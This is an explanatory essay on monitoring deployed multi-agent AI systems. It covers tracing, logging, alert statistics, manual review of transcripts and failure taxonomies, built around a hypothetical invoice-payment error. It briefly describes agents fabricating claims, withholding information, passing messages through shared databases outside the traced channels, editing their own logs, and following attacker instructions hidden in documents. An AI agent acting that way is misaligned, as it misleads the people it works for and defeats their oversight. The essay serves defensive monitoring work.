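# Monitoring deployed multi-agent AI systems: what automated measures can catch and what people still have to read

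## What is being watched, and the two ways to watch it

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that uses tools to complete a task over several steps. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a company database, an email account or a payment system. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads the result and makes the next call, until it stops. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages, hand over work or share tools and data. Companies tend to build these systems piecemeal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how departments automate their own work separately, and then the agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with the agents that set up accounts and payroll.

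A run is one task from start to finish, with all the agents that took part. Each agent leaves a transcript, the readable record of its messages, its actions and, where the operator keeps it, its reasoning. A trace is the linked record of the whole run, which shows which agent called which tool or other agent, and in what order. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms. This matters little for a single agent, but the distinction is useful when there are several, because the fault may lie in what one agent passed to another.

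The field's methods are unsettled, as well as its vocabulary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of a deployed AI system as monitoring. It calls the field's best practices and validated methods nascent.

### A run with no errors in it

A hypothetical company uses five agents to process each supplier invoice. An intake agent reads the document, a matching agent finds its purchase order, a policy agent checks that order against the spending rules, an approval agent decides whether to pay, and a payment agent schedules the transfer.

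An invoice for $4,180 arrives from Hartwell Supplies with no order number. The matching agent searches the order database. The company has never ordered anything from Hartwell Supplies, but the search tool returns the nearest results anyway, and the top one is an order for $4,200 with Hartwell Services, a different firm. The matching agent writes to the policy agent that the invoice matches order 7731, with a small price difference within tolerance. The policy agent looks up order 7731 and correctly reports that it is open, signed and within budget. The approval agent now has a match and a clean policy check, so it approves the invoice. The payment agent schedules the transfer to the bank account printed on the invoice.

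The company paid for goods that nobody ordered, even though every tool call succeeded, every agent finished its part, and the run took about as long as usual. The evidence is in the matching agent's transcript, where the search result names one firm and the message below it treats that firm as a different one. If anything, the policy check made the error harder to see, because it added a true statement about the wrong order.

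*Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems while they run, describes the general pattern, in which an intermediate result looks plausible but lacks support, and a later agent builds a well-formed continuation on it. Reid and colleagues give another, costlier hypothetical example. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks.

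Measurements suggest that quiet failures like these are common. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 example multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and classified the failures. About 75% were plausible but unusable answers that lacked necessary detail or contained a wrong fact, and were found only when someone inspected the output. Program exceptions and timeouts, which conventional software monitoring catches, made up about 8%. Most of the rest were empty answers. These percentages are shares of failures, not of runs. The systems were mostly official examples and tutorials running on small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems.

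Other studies have found the same thing in other settings. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. In these failures, the work passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code) but fell short on security. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports mistakes similar to the one in the Hartwell run. Of 1,430 traces in which agents mishandled evidence or tool results, 567 contained claims with weak, fabricated or unsupported grounding.

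*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to showing daily operation. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. A person looking at the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks kept passing through most of the incidents. In one case, an error page leaked into the material a model was summarising, and the model produced a confident analysis of an industry crisis that had not happened. Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, so the 70% describes how people notice silent failures and doesn't measure how often they occur. The data also cover only one system, whose own operators classified the incidents.

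### Reading and automatic checking

Qualitative inspection means people reading transcripts and traces to understand what happened and why. A reader takes in nearly everything about a few runs and can also use knowledge that isn't in any log, such as the fact that Hartwell Supplies and Hartwell Services are unrelated. This produces an explanation and occasionally uncovers a type of failure that nobody had listed. It takes time from people who know the work.

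A monitor is an automatic process that examines runs and raises alerts. Simple monitors track a signal, which is a number computed from the records, such as tool failures per run. Others pass the transcript to a language-model judge, a language model that reads it against written instructions and returns a label or a score. A monitor can cover every run, but it checks only the fields and questions its designers chose. It produces counts, labels and alerts, so a person still has to work out what happened in a flagged run.

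A monitor that counted tool failures would have found none in the Hartwell run. A rule that compared the supplier's name on the invoice with the name on the order would have flagged the run immediately, with almost no computation. It would also have flagged every honest supplier that trades under two names. But someone has to think of the rule first, and the most likely person is a reviewer who has just read a run like this one.

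Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that one layer of automatic checks had prevented none of them. After people had diagnosed the failures and written checks for them, the same layer could block a repeat in 87% of cases. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it is a good reason to treat reading and monitoring as consecutive jobs rather than alternatives.

Anthropic's guide gives a fair comparison of code-based, model-based and human grading. Checks written as ordinary code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail when a valid result does not look the way the programmer expected. Model-based checks can handle nuance and free-form text, but they cost more, vary between runs, and need calibration against human graders. Human grading is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive. The guide deals mainly with tests during development, but the same trade-offs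 apply to deployed agents.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies, academics and civil society, focuses on monitors that follow an agent as it acts and can halt it or call in a person. It warns that these monitors can also add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents. It lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions. The invoice company can prevent a loss if an alert comes before the transfer, but if it comes an hour later, the company has to try to get the money back.

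The company is invented, and so are the rest of its figures. It handles 50,000 runs a day, with five agents in each. A serious failure, meaning a payment to the wrong party or in the wrong amount, occurs in 1 run in 2,000, or 25 a day. Four reviewers read runs by hand. A careful reading takes 15 minutes and each reviewer reads for six hours a day, so each reads 24 runs. Together they read 96, about 0.2% of the day's runs. The company would need nearly 2,100 reviewers to read them all.

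### Four outcomes of an alarm

For any run, a monitor either raises an alert or doesn't, and the run either contains a real failure or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The run contains a real failure | The run is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | Caught failure | False alarm |
| The monitor stays silent | Missed failure | Correct silence |

Four fractions summarise how often each possibility comes up.

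- Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags: caught failures ÷ (caught failures + missed failures).
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures: caught failures ÷ (caught failures + false alarms).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the monitor flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences).
- The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the failure in question: (caught failures + missed failures) ÷ all runs.

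At the invoice company, the base rate is 25 ÷ 50,000, or 0.05%. If a monitor flags 15 of the day's 25 serious failures, its recall is 60%, and 10 bad payments go out without an alert.

People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate because both concern false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real failures, while the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that trigger an alert. The company has 49,975 sound runs a day and very few failures, so a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still produce mostly false alerts.

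Overall accuracy, the share of runs on which the monitor is right, is close to useless here. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right on 49,975 of 50,000 runs, giving it 99.95% accuracy despite zero recall.

Reviewers who read the alerts can count only two of the table's categories, the caught failures and the false alarms. Missed failures and correct silences are mixed together in the cases that raised no alert, which nobody has read. The company therefore cannot work out recall from its alerts alone.

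The columns also depend on a reader being able to tell a failure from a sound run. A reader usually can when an agent has paid the wrong firm. It is harder when a bank uses agents to take on new clients, because a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give this example in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, and add that the decision takes expertise in the subject as well as skill at sorting alerts.

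### The problem of scale in 2026

More broadly, Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that companies do not have. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In their view, no mature monitoring yet exists for the volume and complexity of current deployments. Meanwhile, between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use.

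They see three burdens in monitoring. A bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would pay heavily to keep and process the records, which would be split among several firms. Checking the records in real time would take more computing. People would then have to read the alerts, and computer security is a discouraging precedent because analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

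This opinion article does not measure how many companies lack adequate monitoring. One of its figures also weakens the point about computing. Anthropic cut the overhead of its real-time classifiers, which detect policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the more compute-intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen report no comparable saving in human review, which is probably where the shortage lies. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, also list scaling human-driven monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by Srikumar, who is also the first-named author of the Partnership on AI report.

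Deployed agent systems in 2025 relied heavily on people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. In 68%, the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues warn against reading these as fixed rates, since their respondents probably came disproportionately from their own professional networks and the field was changing quickly. Relying on people works best where someone checks each result before anything depends on it, which nobody does when a system processes 50,000 invoices a day.

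Operators could restrict agents instead of watching them, by confining them to sealed-off environments and limiting what they can do. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter but argue that they work only against failures somebody predicted. The Hartwell payment supports their point. A $5,000 cap on automatic payments would not have stopped it, and a ban on paying invoices without an order number would have worked only if someone had thought to impose it beforehand.

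For now, they recommend that companies monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily than low-stakes ones, and log at a useful level of detail without keeping every reasoning step and tool call. Choosing that level is not easy. In the Hartwell run, the record worth keeping was a list of search results, and a company that stored only the messages between agents would have discarded it.

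## Deciding what to record

If the company had not stored the search results from the Hartwell run, neither a reviewer nor a monitor could have found the mistake. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that later processing cannot faithfully recover evidence that a system did not record while it ran.

A large record can still leave out the information the company needs. Timings, error codes and usage figures would explain why a run was slow or expensive, but the Hartwell run was neither. Before a run starts, the company has to decide which questions it will want to answer about it.

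### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a hand-over to another agent. A span holds the operation's name, start time, end time and status, along with any other fields the software attaches. It also holds identifiers for the trace, itself and its parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to. A program can use these identifiers to reassemble thousands of scattered records into nested runs.

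Engineers already use spans for ordinary software that runs across many machines. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for software records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends spans to agents, with standard names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. For systems with several agents, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, adds that the calling agent should record the hand-over and the agent it calls should record its own work under its own name. If that name is missing, the work shows up as "Unknown".

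The table shows the Hartwell run recorded this way. It leaves out several model calls. Every span has the status "OK".

| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Operation | Seconds | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Invoice queue | Hand-over to intake agent | 0–24 | Invoice for $4,180, Hartwell Supplies, no order number |
| 2 | 1 | Intake agent | Model call | 0–3 | Supplier, amount and bank account |
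| 3 | 1 | Intake agent | Hand-over to matching agent | 3–24 | The invoice details |
| 4 | 3 | Matching agent | Tool call, order search | 4–5 | Top result is order 7731, Hartwell Services, $4,200 |
| 5 | 3 | Matching agent | Model call | 5–8 | Invoice matches order 7731, price within tolerance |
| 6 | 3 | Matching agent | Hand-over to policy agent | 8–24 | The claimed match |
| 7 | 6 | Policy agent | Tool call, order lookup | 9–10 | Order 7731 is open, signed and within budget |
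| 8 | 6 | Policy agent | Hand-over to approval agent | 13–24 | The claimed match and a clean policy check |
| 9 | 8 | Approval agent | Model call | 14–17 | Approved |
| 10 | 8 | Approval agent | Hand-over to payment agent | 17–24 | The approval |
| 11 | 10 | Payment agent | Tool call, schedule transfer | 19–20 | $4,180 to the account on the invoice |

A reviewer who starts from the bad payment in span 11 can follow its parent spans up through 10, 8 and 6 to span 3, where the matching agent's work begins, and find the wrong firm's name in span 4.

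This works only if the trace identifier is passed along at every hand-over. Inside one program, the tracing software usually does this automatically. Between programs, the caller has to attach the identifier to the message and the receiver has to read it. A message queue or an agent bought from another company can drop it, and the receiving software then starts a new trace.

Suppose that happens when the policy agent takes over. Spans 7 to 11 become a separate trace, which contains a clean policy check, an approval and a successful transfer. The evidence against the payment is in another trace with no link to this one. Timestamps would not be enough to pair the two traces, because at 50,000 runs a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 14 runs of this length are in progress at any moment. A search for "7731" might work if the company stored the text. Each invoice also counts as two runs,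 which distorts every per-run figure.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, show the benefit of an intact identifier with sample log lines from a refund system. The refund interface rejects a request because a required reason code is missing, and the error appears under the agent that made the request. A warning logged under the same identifier a third of a second earlier shows that the policy agent had produced its answer with the wrong field names.

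Shared tool accounts cause a similar loss. If all five invoice agents use one account to log in to the supplier database and one of them changes somebody's bank details, the database log shows only that one of the five did it. The trace may identify which one, but if the change came through a route that the tracing software does not cover, the account name is the only evidence left, and all five agents share it. Wang, Pei and colleagues list misuse of delegated credentials and actions under an unverified identity among the security failures of agents. Giving each agent its own account, and passing the trace identifier with each call, makes both failures easier to find.

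### Where, what and how to log

Wang, Sun and colleagues sort logging systems by where they observe, what they keep and how they capture it. A system can observe a whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or exchanges between agents or components. It can keep agents' identities and states, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and the permissions an agent acted under.

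They found that existing systems record each agent's local activity well but exchanges between agents less consistently. Recording both ends of an exchange does not establish that the two records belong together, as the broken Hartwell trace shows. Records of reasoning and permissions are also patchy, because software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to set it up to record why the agent made the call and who allowed it. For the payment agent, the permission record would include its spending limit and whether it could pay an invoice without an order number.

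The survey covers research systems and leaves out most industrial documentation, so it is weak evidence about what companies log and more useful as a checklist.

Most systems build the recording into the agent software. This captures context such as the agent's name and the message it was answering, but ties the record to that software. Other systems intercept traffic from outside, at a gateway, a network connection or the operating system. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of one such tool, which captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. An outside recorder can catch activity that the agent software never reported, but its records often don't show which agent was responsible or what the agent was trying to do. Wang, Sun and colleagues found few systems that combine the two approaches. The invoice company has good reason to combine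 them, at least for the payment system, where a gateway could record every transfer along with the agent's account and the trace identifier.

The trace has to include each agent's inputs and outputs, so built-in recording designed for ordinary software is not enough by itself. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that in ordinary distributed software, fixed interfaces and program logic largely determine what one service sends another. But an agent composes its inputs and outputs as it goes, and they can differ between two runs of the same task.

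The usual records can look healthy even when an agent has made a mistake, as two examples show. A medical scheduling agent is told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but it cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can still return a success code. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span completes normally. The order of the calls is enough to expose the scheduling mistake, but only someone who can read the receipt and the classification can spot the expenses mistake.

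Wang, Pei and colleagues also suggest saving an agent's memory and the state of its environment at each step, so that operators can return the agent to an earlier point. They suggest recording some of the model's internal numbers, such as the scores it assigns to possible next words, but this is practical mainly for companies that run an open model on their own machines.

### The state of the shared format

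OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have the status "Development", so field names can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that release 1.42.0 had moved all these conventions to a separate repository, and the notice on the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, confirms it. According to TrueFoundry (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, the new repository had no official release by August 21.

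OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and individual frameworks have rival conventions that solve the same problems with incompatible names, according to the abstract of a talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026).

A mismatch is easy to overlook. If the matching agent's software records the provider under the old name and a dashboard queries the new one, the dashboard can show zero without raising an error. The company should use one version of the conventions for all five agents, store the version number with each trace, and check after every update that the fields still arrive. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes connecting each new agent framework to the conventions as substantial work. OpenTelemetry's developers have been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it while engineers review the plan and the code.

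### What to keep

Before the June move, the agent conventions made recording message text opt-in. With that default, the Hartwell trace would show that the matching agent called a model and how much text went in and out, but not the chat history, which contains the search results.

Storing full text may take less space than people fear. Suppose an invoice run produces 400 kilobytes of text. At 50,000 runs a day, the company would store 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. Searchable storage costs more than a bare disk, and agents that write software for hours produce far longer transcripts, but the invoice company can probably afford to keep everything for a while.

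Privacy is the harder objection, because the text contains names, bank details and whatever else suppliers put in their documents. AgentLeak, a study described by Wang, Sun and colleagues, found that sensitive information can spread through messages between agents even when it is absent from the final output. A log of those messages is one more copy to protect. Deleting all names would protect people, but it would have destroyed the evidence in the Hartwell run. It would be better to replace each name or account number with the same code each time it appears. A reviewer could still see that the two firms were different, although not that their names were confusingly similar. A few authorised people could have access to the originals.

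Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it acts or answers. It might show whether the matching agent noticed the difference between the two names and dismissed it, or never mentioned it. It may not accurately explain why the model acted, and some model providers supply only a summary. It can also repeat private details from the documents. But without it, reviewers have to guess at the agent's reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a system called Watson that reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, and they class the result as inference. The original reasoning text is worth keeping for as long as the rest of the transcript.

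How long to keep records depends on how long failures take to discover. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days and its accountants reconcile supplier payments every quarter, they will find many of the bad payments after the transcripts have been deleted. The company could keep the full text for six months and the timings and identifiers for longer, and exempt any disputed run from deletion.

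Sampling at the point of recording means storing only some runs. This saves money in proportion to the number of runs discarded, but it also loses records of serious failures. If the company stores a random 10% of its runs, it keeps on average 2.5 of the day's 25 serious failures. A type of failure that happens once a month would appear in the records about once in ten months. Storing every run and drawing a random sample for people to read is much safer, because the other runs are still there if somebody needs them.

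Software that decides at the start of a run whether to record it cannot know how the run will end. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for this decision include the operation, the provider and the model. Software that decides at the end can keep every run with an error or a long delay, but the Hartwell run had neither. The decision must also apply to the whole trace. If each of the five agents independently kept 10% of its own records, only 1 run in 100,000 would have a complete trace, or one every two days.

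Srikumar and Nguyen advise logging at a useful level of detail but don't explain how to find that level. Wang, Sun and colleagues propose an experiment in which analysts withhold one type of record at a time and see whether they can still reach the right answer. They leave this for future work, so there is no tested list of essential record types yet. A company can still run the experiment on its own past failures.

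### Messages outside the expected channels

Recording software covers only the channels its designers knew about, but two agents can communicate through any place where one can write and the other can read, such as a shared folder or a database comment field. Suppose the matching agent adds a note to order 7731 saying that Hartwell Supplies is an approved alternative name. The next day, the policy agent reads the note while checking a different invoice. One trace records the database update and another records the lookup, but nothing connects the two traces, even though each is complete.

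One agent can influence another through shared tools, and that influence might not appear as a message. A single agent can also leave notes for itself, but the number of possible routes grows quickly as agents and shared tools are added, so this gap is characteristic of multi-agent records. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe are not necessarily safe as a group, and the gap limits what a company can learn about the group from reading each transcript separately.

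The remedy is to record activity at the shared resource as well as at the agent. The database should log who wrote each note, who read it and under which trace identifier. The company can then compare the resource's logs with the agents' traces. If the payment system shows 50,000 transfers in a day and the traces show 49,990, ten came by a route that the traces didn't cover. Blocking unnecessary routes also helps. For example, a policy agent that only checks orders doesn't need permission to edit them.

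### Keeping logs where agents cannot write

An agent that can edit its own log can remove or alter records that reviewers need, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It might delete old files to free up disk space, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice.

A permanent record of an agent's actions can reveal unsafe operations that a log of final results would miss. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran 96 trials of small business tasks and planted a faulty decision in 72 of them. When the agent got a chance to repair its work after a failure, the final result was correct in 99% of trials, but the agent had avoided unsafe operations in only 50%. In the order-processing tasks, for example, an agent could correct an order's final status but could not erase the audit record of having changed the wrong order first. These percentages depend on the planted faults.

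The agents' accounts should have permission to add records to the log but not to change or delete them, and their tools should have no other access to the system that stores it. These restrictions protect a record only after it reaches the log. If the matching agent supplied its own summary of the search, the log would preserve its statement that the invoice matched order 7731, whether or not the results supported it. The search tool or the gateway should therefore send the raw results directly to the log.

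## Reading logs by hand, and where it stops working

Once the company has complete traces, its reviewers can start reading them, but they don't yet know what to look for. Social scientists have long had the same problem with interviews. One of their methods, grounded theory, is to read the material first and build categories from it.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues applied this method to agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts read 150 traces from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld's agents operate simulated phone apps, and AG2 is a general toolkit for conversations between agents. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the work, so each trace took at least 48 minutes of expert time on average. The invoice company allows 15 minutes per run, which is probably enough to label a run but not to work out what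 the labels should be.

### From notes to a list of failure types

The company should start by drawing a random sample from all the runs its agents completed and pulling the full trace for each. Reading only the runs that ended badly would miss problems in runs that reached the right answer, and the invoice company doesn't know which of its runs ended badly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reads only failed runs because it aims to follow how errors spread, and it acknowledges that this leaves out problems in successful ones. Disputed payments are worth reading too, but separately, because adding them to the random sample would inflate every failure rate.

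Reviewers then read each trace without any categories and write a note wherever something looks wrong. A note should describe what happened and where. "Hallucination" is a poor note because it could apply to a dozen different mistakes. Suppose the reviewers read 60 runs, which takes 15 hours, and these are three of their notes:

- The matching agent reported a match with order 7731, but the search result names a different firm.
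- The matching agent reported a match with an order for printer paper, but the invoice is for chairs.
- The intake agent passed on a due date that does not appear on the invoice.

The reviewers compare each new note with the earlier ones and group similar ones. The first two notes describe the same mistake, so they become a failure type, "unsupported match". The third becomes a separate type. Each type needs a definition, an example and a near miss. The definition of "unsupported match" might be "an agent reports that an invoice matches an order, although the search result shows a different supplier or different goods". The example is the Hartwell run, and the near miss is a supplier that trades under two names, both listed in the company's database. Reviewers should be able to give one run several labels, since a failure often has several causes.

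Next, two or more people label the same runs separately, using the draft list. They compare their labels, argue about the differences, rewrite the definitions that caused them and label a fresh batch. They need a fresh batch because reviewers who have just discussed a run will agree about it whether or not the definition has improved. In Cemri and colleagues' study, three annotators did three rounds of this, with five traces in each.

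The reading stops when new runs no longer produce new types, a point that grounded theory calls saturation.

### Measuring agreement

When most runs are sound, the share of runs that two reviewers label the same way can make their judgments look more consistent than they are, because two people who call nearly every run sound will nearly always agree by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 100 runs and record whether an agent made an unsupported claim.

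| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer answers "yes" 20% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs and "no" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, giving a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

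κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, agreement is moderate from 0.40 and substantial from 0.60. The value here is low because the reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 runs that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each reviewer had flagged half the runs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. If both reviewers answer "no" for every run, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. That would happen to the invoice company if it tested its reviewers on 100 random runs and asked about wrong payments, since such a sample almost never contains one. The agreement test therefore needs a batch with a reasonable number of failures, even though the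 company can't use that batch to estimate a failure rate.

Cemri and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88 over their three rounds, and 0.79 on systems they had not used to build the list. Both figures are high, but the three rounds covered only 15 traces, and people who have spent weeks discussing definitions will probably apply them more consistently than newly hired reviewers would. The result on unseen systems is the better guide to how well the list works elsewhere.

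### Fourteen types, and the ones they leave out

The list, known as MAST, has 14 failure types in three groups. Cemri and colleagues estimated how common each type is by using a language model to label 1,642 traces. The types' shares add up to about 100%, so each is a percentage of all labels, not of runs.

| Group | Failure type | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a stated requirement | 11.8% |
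| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents carry on after they should stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
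| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on what another needs | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it receives | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% |
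| Verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

These shares vary between sets of traces. An earlier set of just over 200 traces, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gave 41.8% for the first group, 36.9% for the second and 21.3% for the third. In the larger set, they are about 44%, 32% and 24%. The order is the same, but the share of the second group, failures between agents, is almost five points lower. The traces also come from agents doing coding, maths and similar test tasks, so there is little reason to expect the same mix in an invoice system.

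Later work has questioned the list's coverage more than its individual types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that MAST concentrates on design faults, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles, and that systems can also fail silently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures of forecasting agents to types on the list. Two fit, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint for the sake of consensus, did not match any single type.

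The Hartwell run doesn't fit well either. The approval agent's failure to question the match could count as incomplete verification, but MAST has no type for the original error, an agent misreading a search result. A reviewer who started from the 14 types would have labelled the approval agent's failure and might have stopped there. A published list is more useful after the open reading, as a check for types the reviewers might have missed.

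### Mistakes visible only in comparison

Some mistakes are visible only when a reader compares one agent's output with another agent's input. Cemri and colleagues give an example of information withholding in which a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent finds in the documentation that the login name has to be a phone number, but doesn't tell the supervisor, and the login fails. A monitor could count the failed logins, but somebody has to read both agents' logs to learn that one had the information the other needed.

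A run with no error messages can still contain this kind of gap. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the information. In one, the agents had to agree on a route across a street map, and only the second agent's copy showed the walls. That agent listed the walls with rows and columns swapped, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). The first agent corrected some coordinates but never challenged the list of walls, and the misplaced walls shaped the agreed route.

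The agents appear diligent in the conversation. They asked questions, combined their maps and checked the route step by step. A reader can see the mistake only by comparing the second agent's message with the map that agent had received. The policy check in the Hartwell run was misleading in the same way.

A group of agents can also fail in how it reaches its conclusion. Reid and colleagues call one such failure conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts, and those with a correct minority view gave it up under pressure to agree. Counting the agents that supported the final forecast would have made it look stronger than it was.

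### How much reading it takes

Reading one day's 50,000 runs would take 12,500 hours. The company's four reviewers have 24 hours a day between them, so they would need 521 working days, or about two years.

They have to sample, and a sample with no failures in it proves less than people tend to assume. If a share p of all runs contains a serious failure, the chance that n randomly drawn runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

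(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose the reviewers read 300 random runs, which takes them just over three days, and find no serious failure. They can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. But 1% of 50,000 is 500 bad payments a day, 20 times the true figure of 25. Finding no serious failure was also likely, since 86% of samples this size would contain none.

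By the same rule, the reviewers would need to read about 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious failure. That would take 1,500 hours, or around 62 working days. They would find three serious failures on average, and more than 1,500 bad payments would go out in that time.

Hand reading works much better for common problems. Reading 60 runs gives a 95% chance of seeing a given failure type that occurs in 5% of runs, and reading 300 gives the same chance for one that occurs in 1%. So a few days of reading is enough to learn most of what regularly goes wrong.

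The rule also limits what reviewers can conclude from saturation. If the last 50 runs produced no new type, unlisted types could still affect up to about 6% of runs, or 3,000 a day. That limit is slightly too low, because the reviewers chose to stop after a stretch with no new types. Each unlisted type may be rare but can still do as much harm as a common one.

The reviewers are more likely to find failures if they read runs that somebody has reason to doubt, such as those behind supplier complaints or reversed payments. An afternoon of this may turn up more failures than a month of random reading, but it won't show how many failures never led to a complaint.

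### When experts disagree

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they spotted only 80% of the serious ones, 300 clean runs would count as 240, and the bound would rise slightly, from 1% to 1.25%. Disagreement about what counts as a failure is a bigger problem, because the company can't fix it by reading more runs.

Sun and colleagues asked four experts to label the same 100 puzzle runs, half of them failures. The experts did not know which model had produced a run or how it had scored. They answered four questions about each run, using a shared guide with definitions, borderline cases and worked examples. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two readers, to measure how well the experts agreed.

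| Question about the run | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Can every claim be traced to information one of the agents had? | 0.398 |
| Did either agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.650 |
| Did the agents combine both views before deciding? | 0.694 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before the run ended? | 0.567 |

The experts agreed least on fabricated values, which are the closest thing here to the false match in the Hartwell run. Agreement was low between every pair of experts, with kappas from 0.306 to 0.494, so no single expert accounted for it. Sun and colleagues explain that readers who have to find every invented value in a long chain of deductions must decide how strict to be, and people differ in how strict they are. The experts disagreed this much even though they were reading logs of puzzles, where they could look up everything each agent had been given.

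Invoice reviewers might not do as badly, because an invoice run is fairly short and checking a supplier's name takes less judgement than tracing dozens of coordinates. A bank's reviewers, who have to decide whether an agent treated a client fairly, might do worse.

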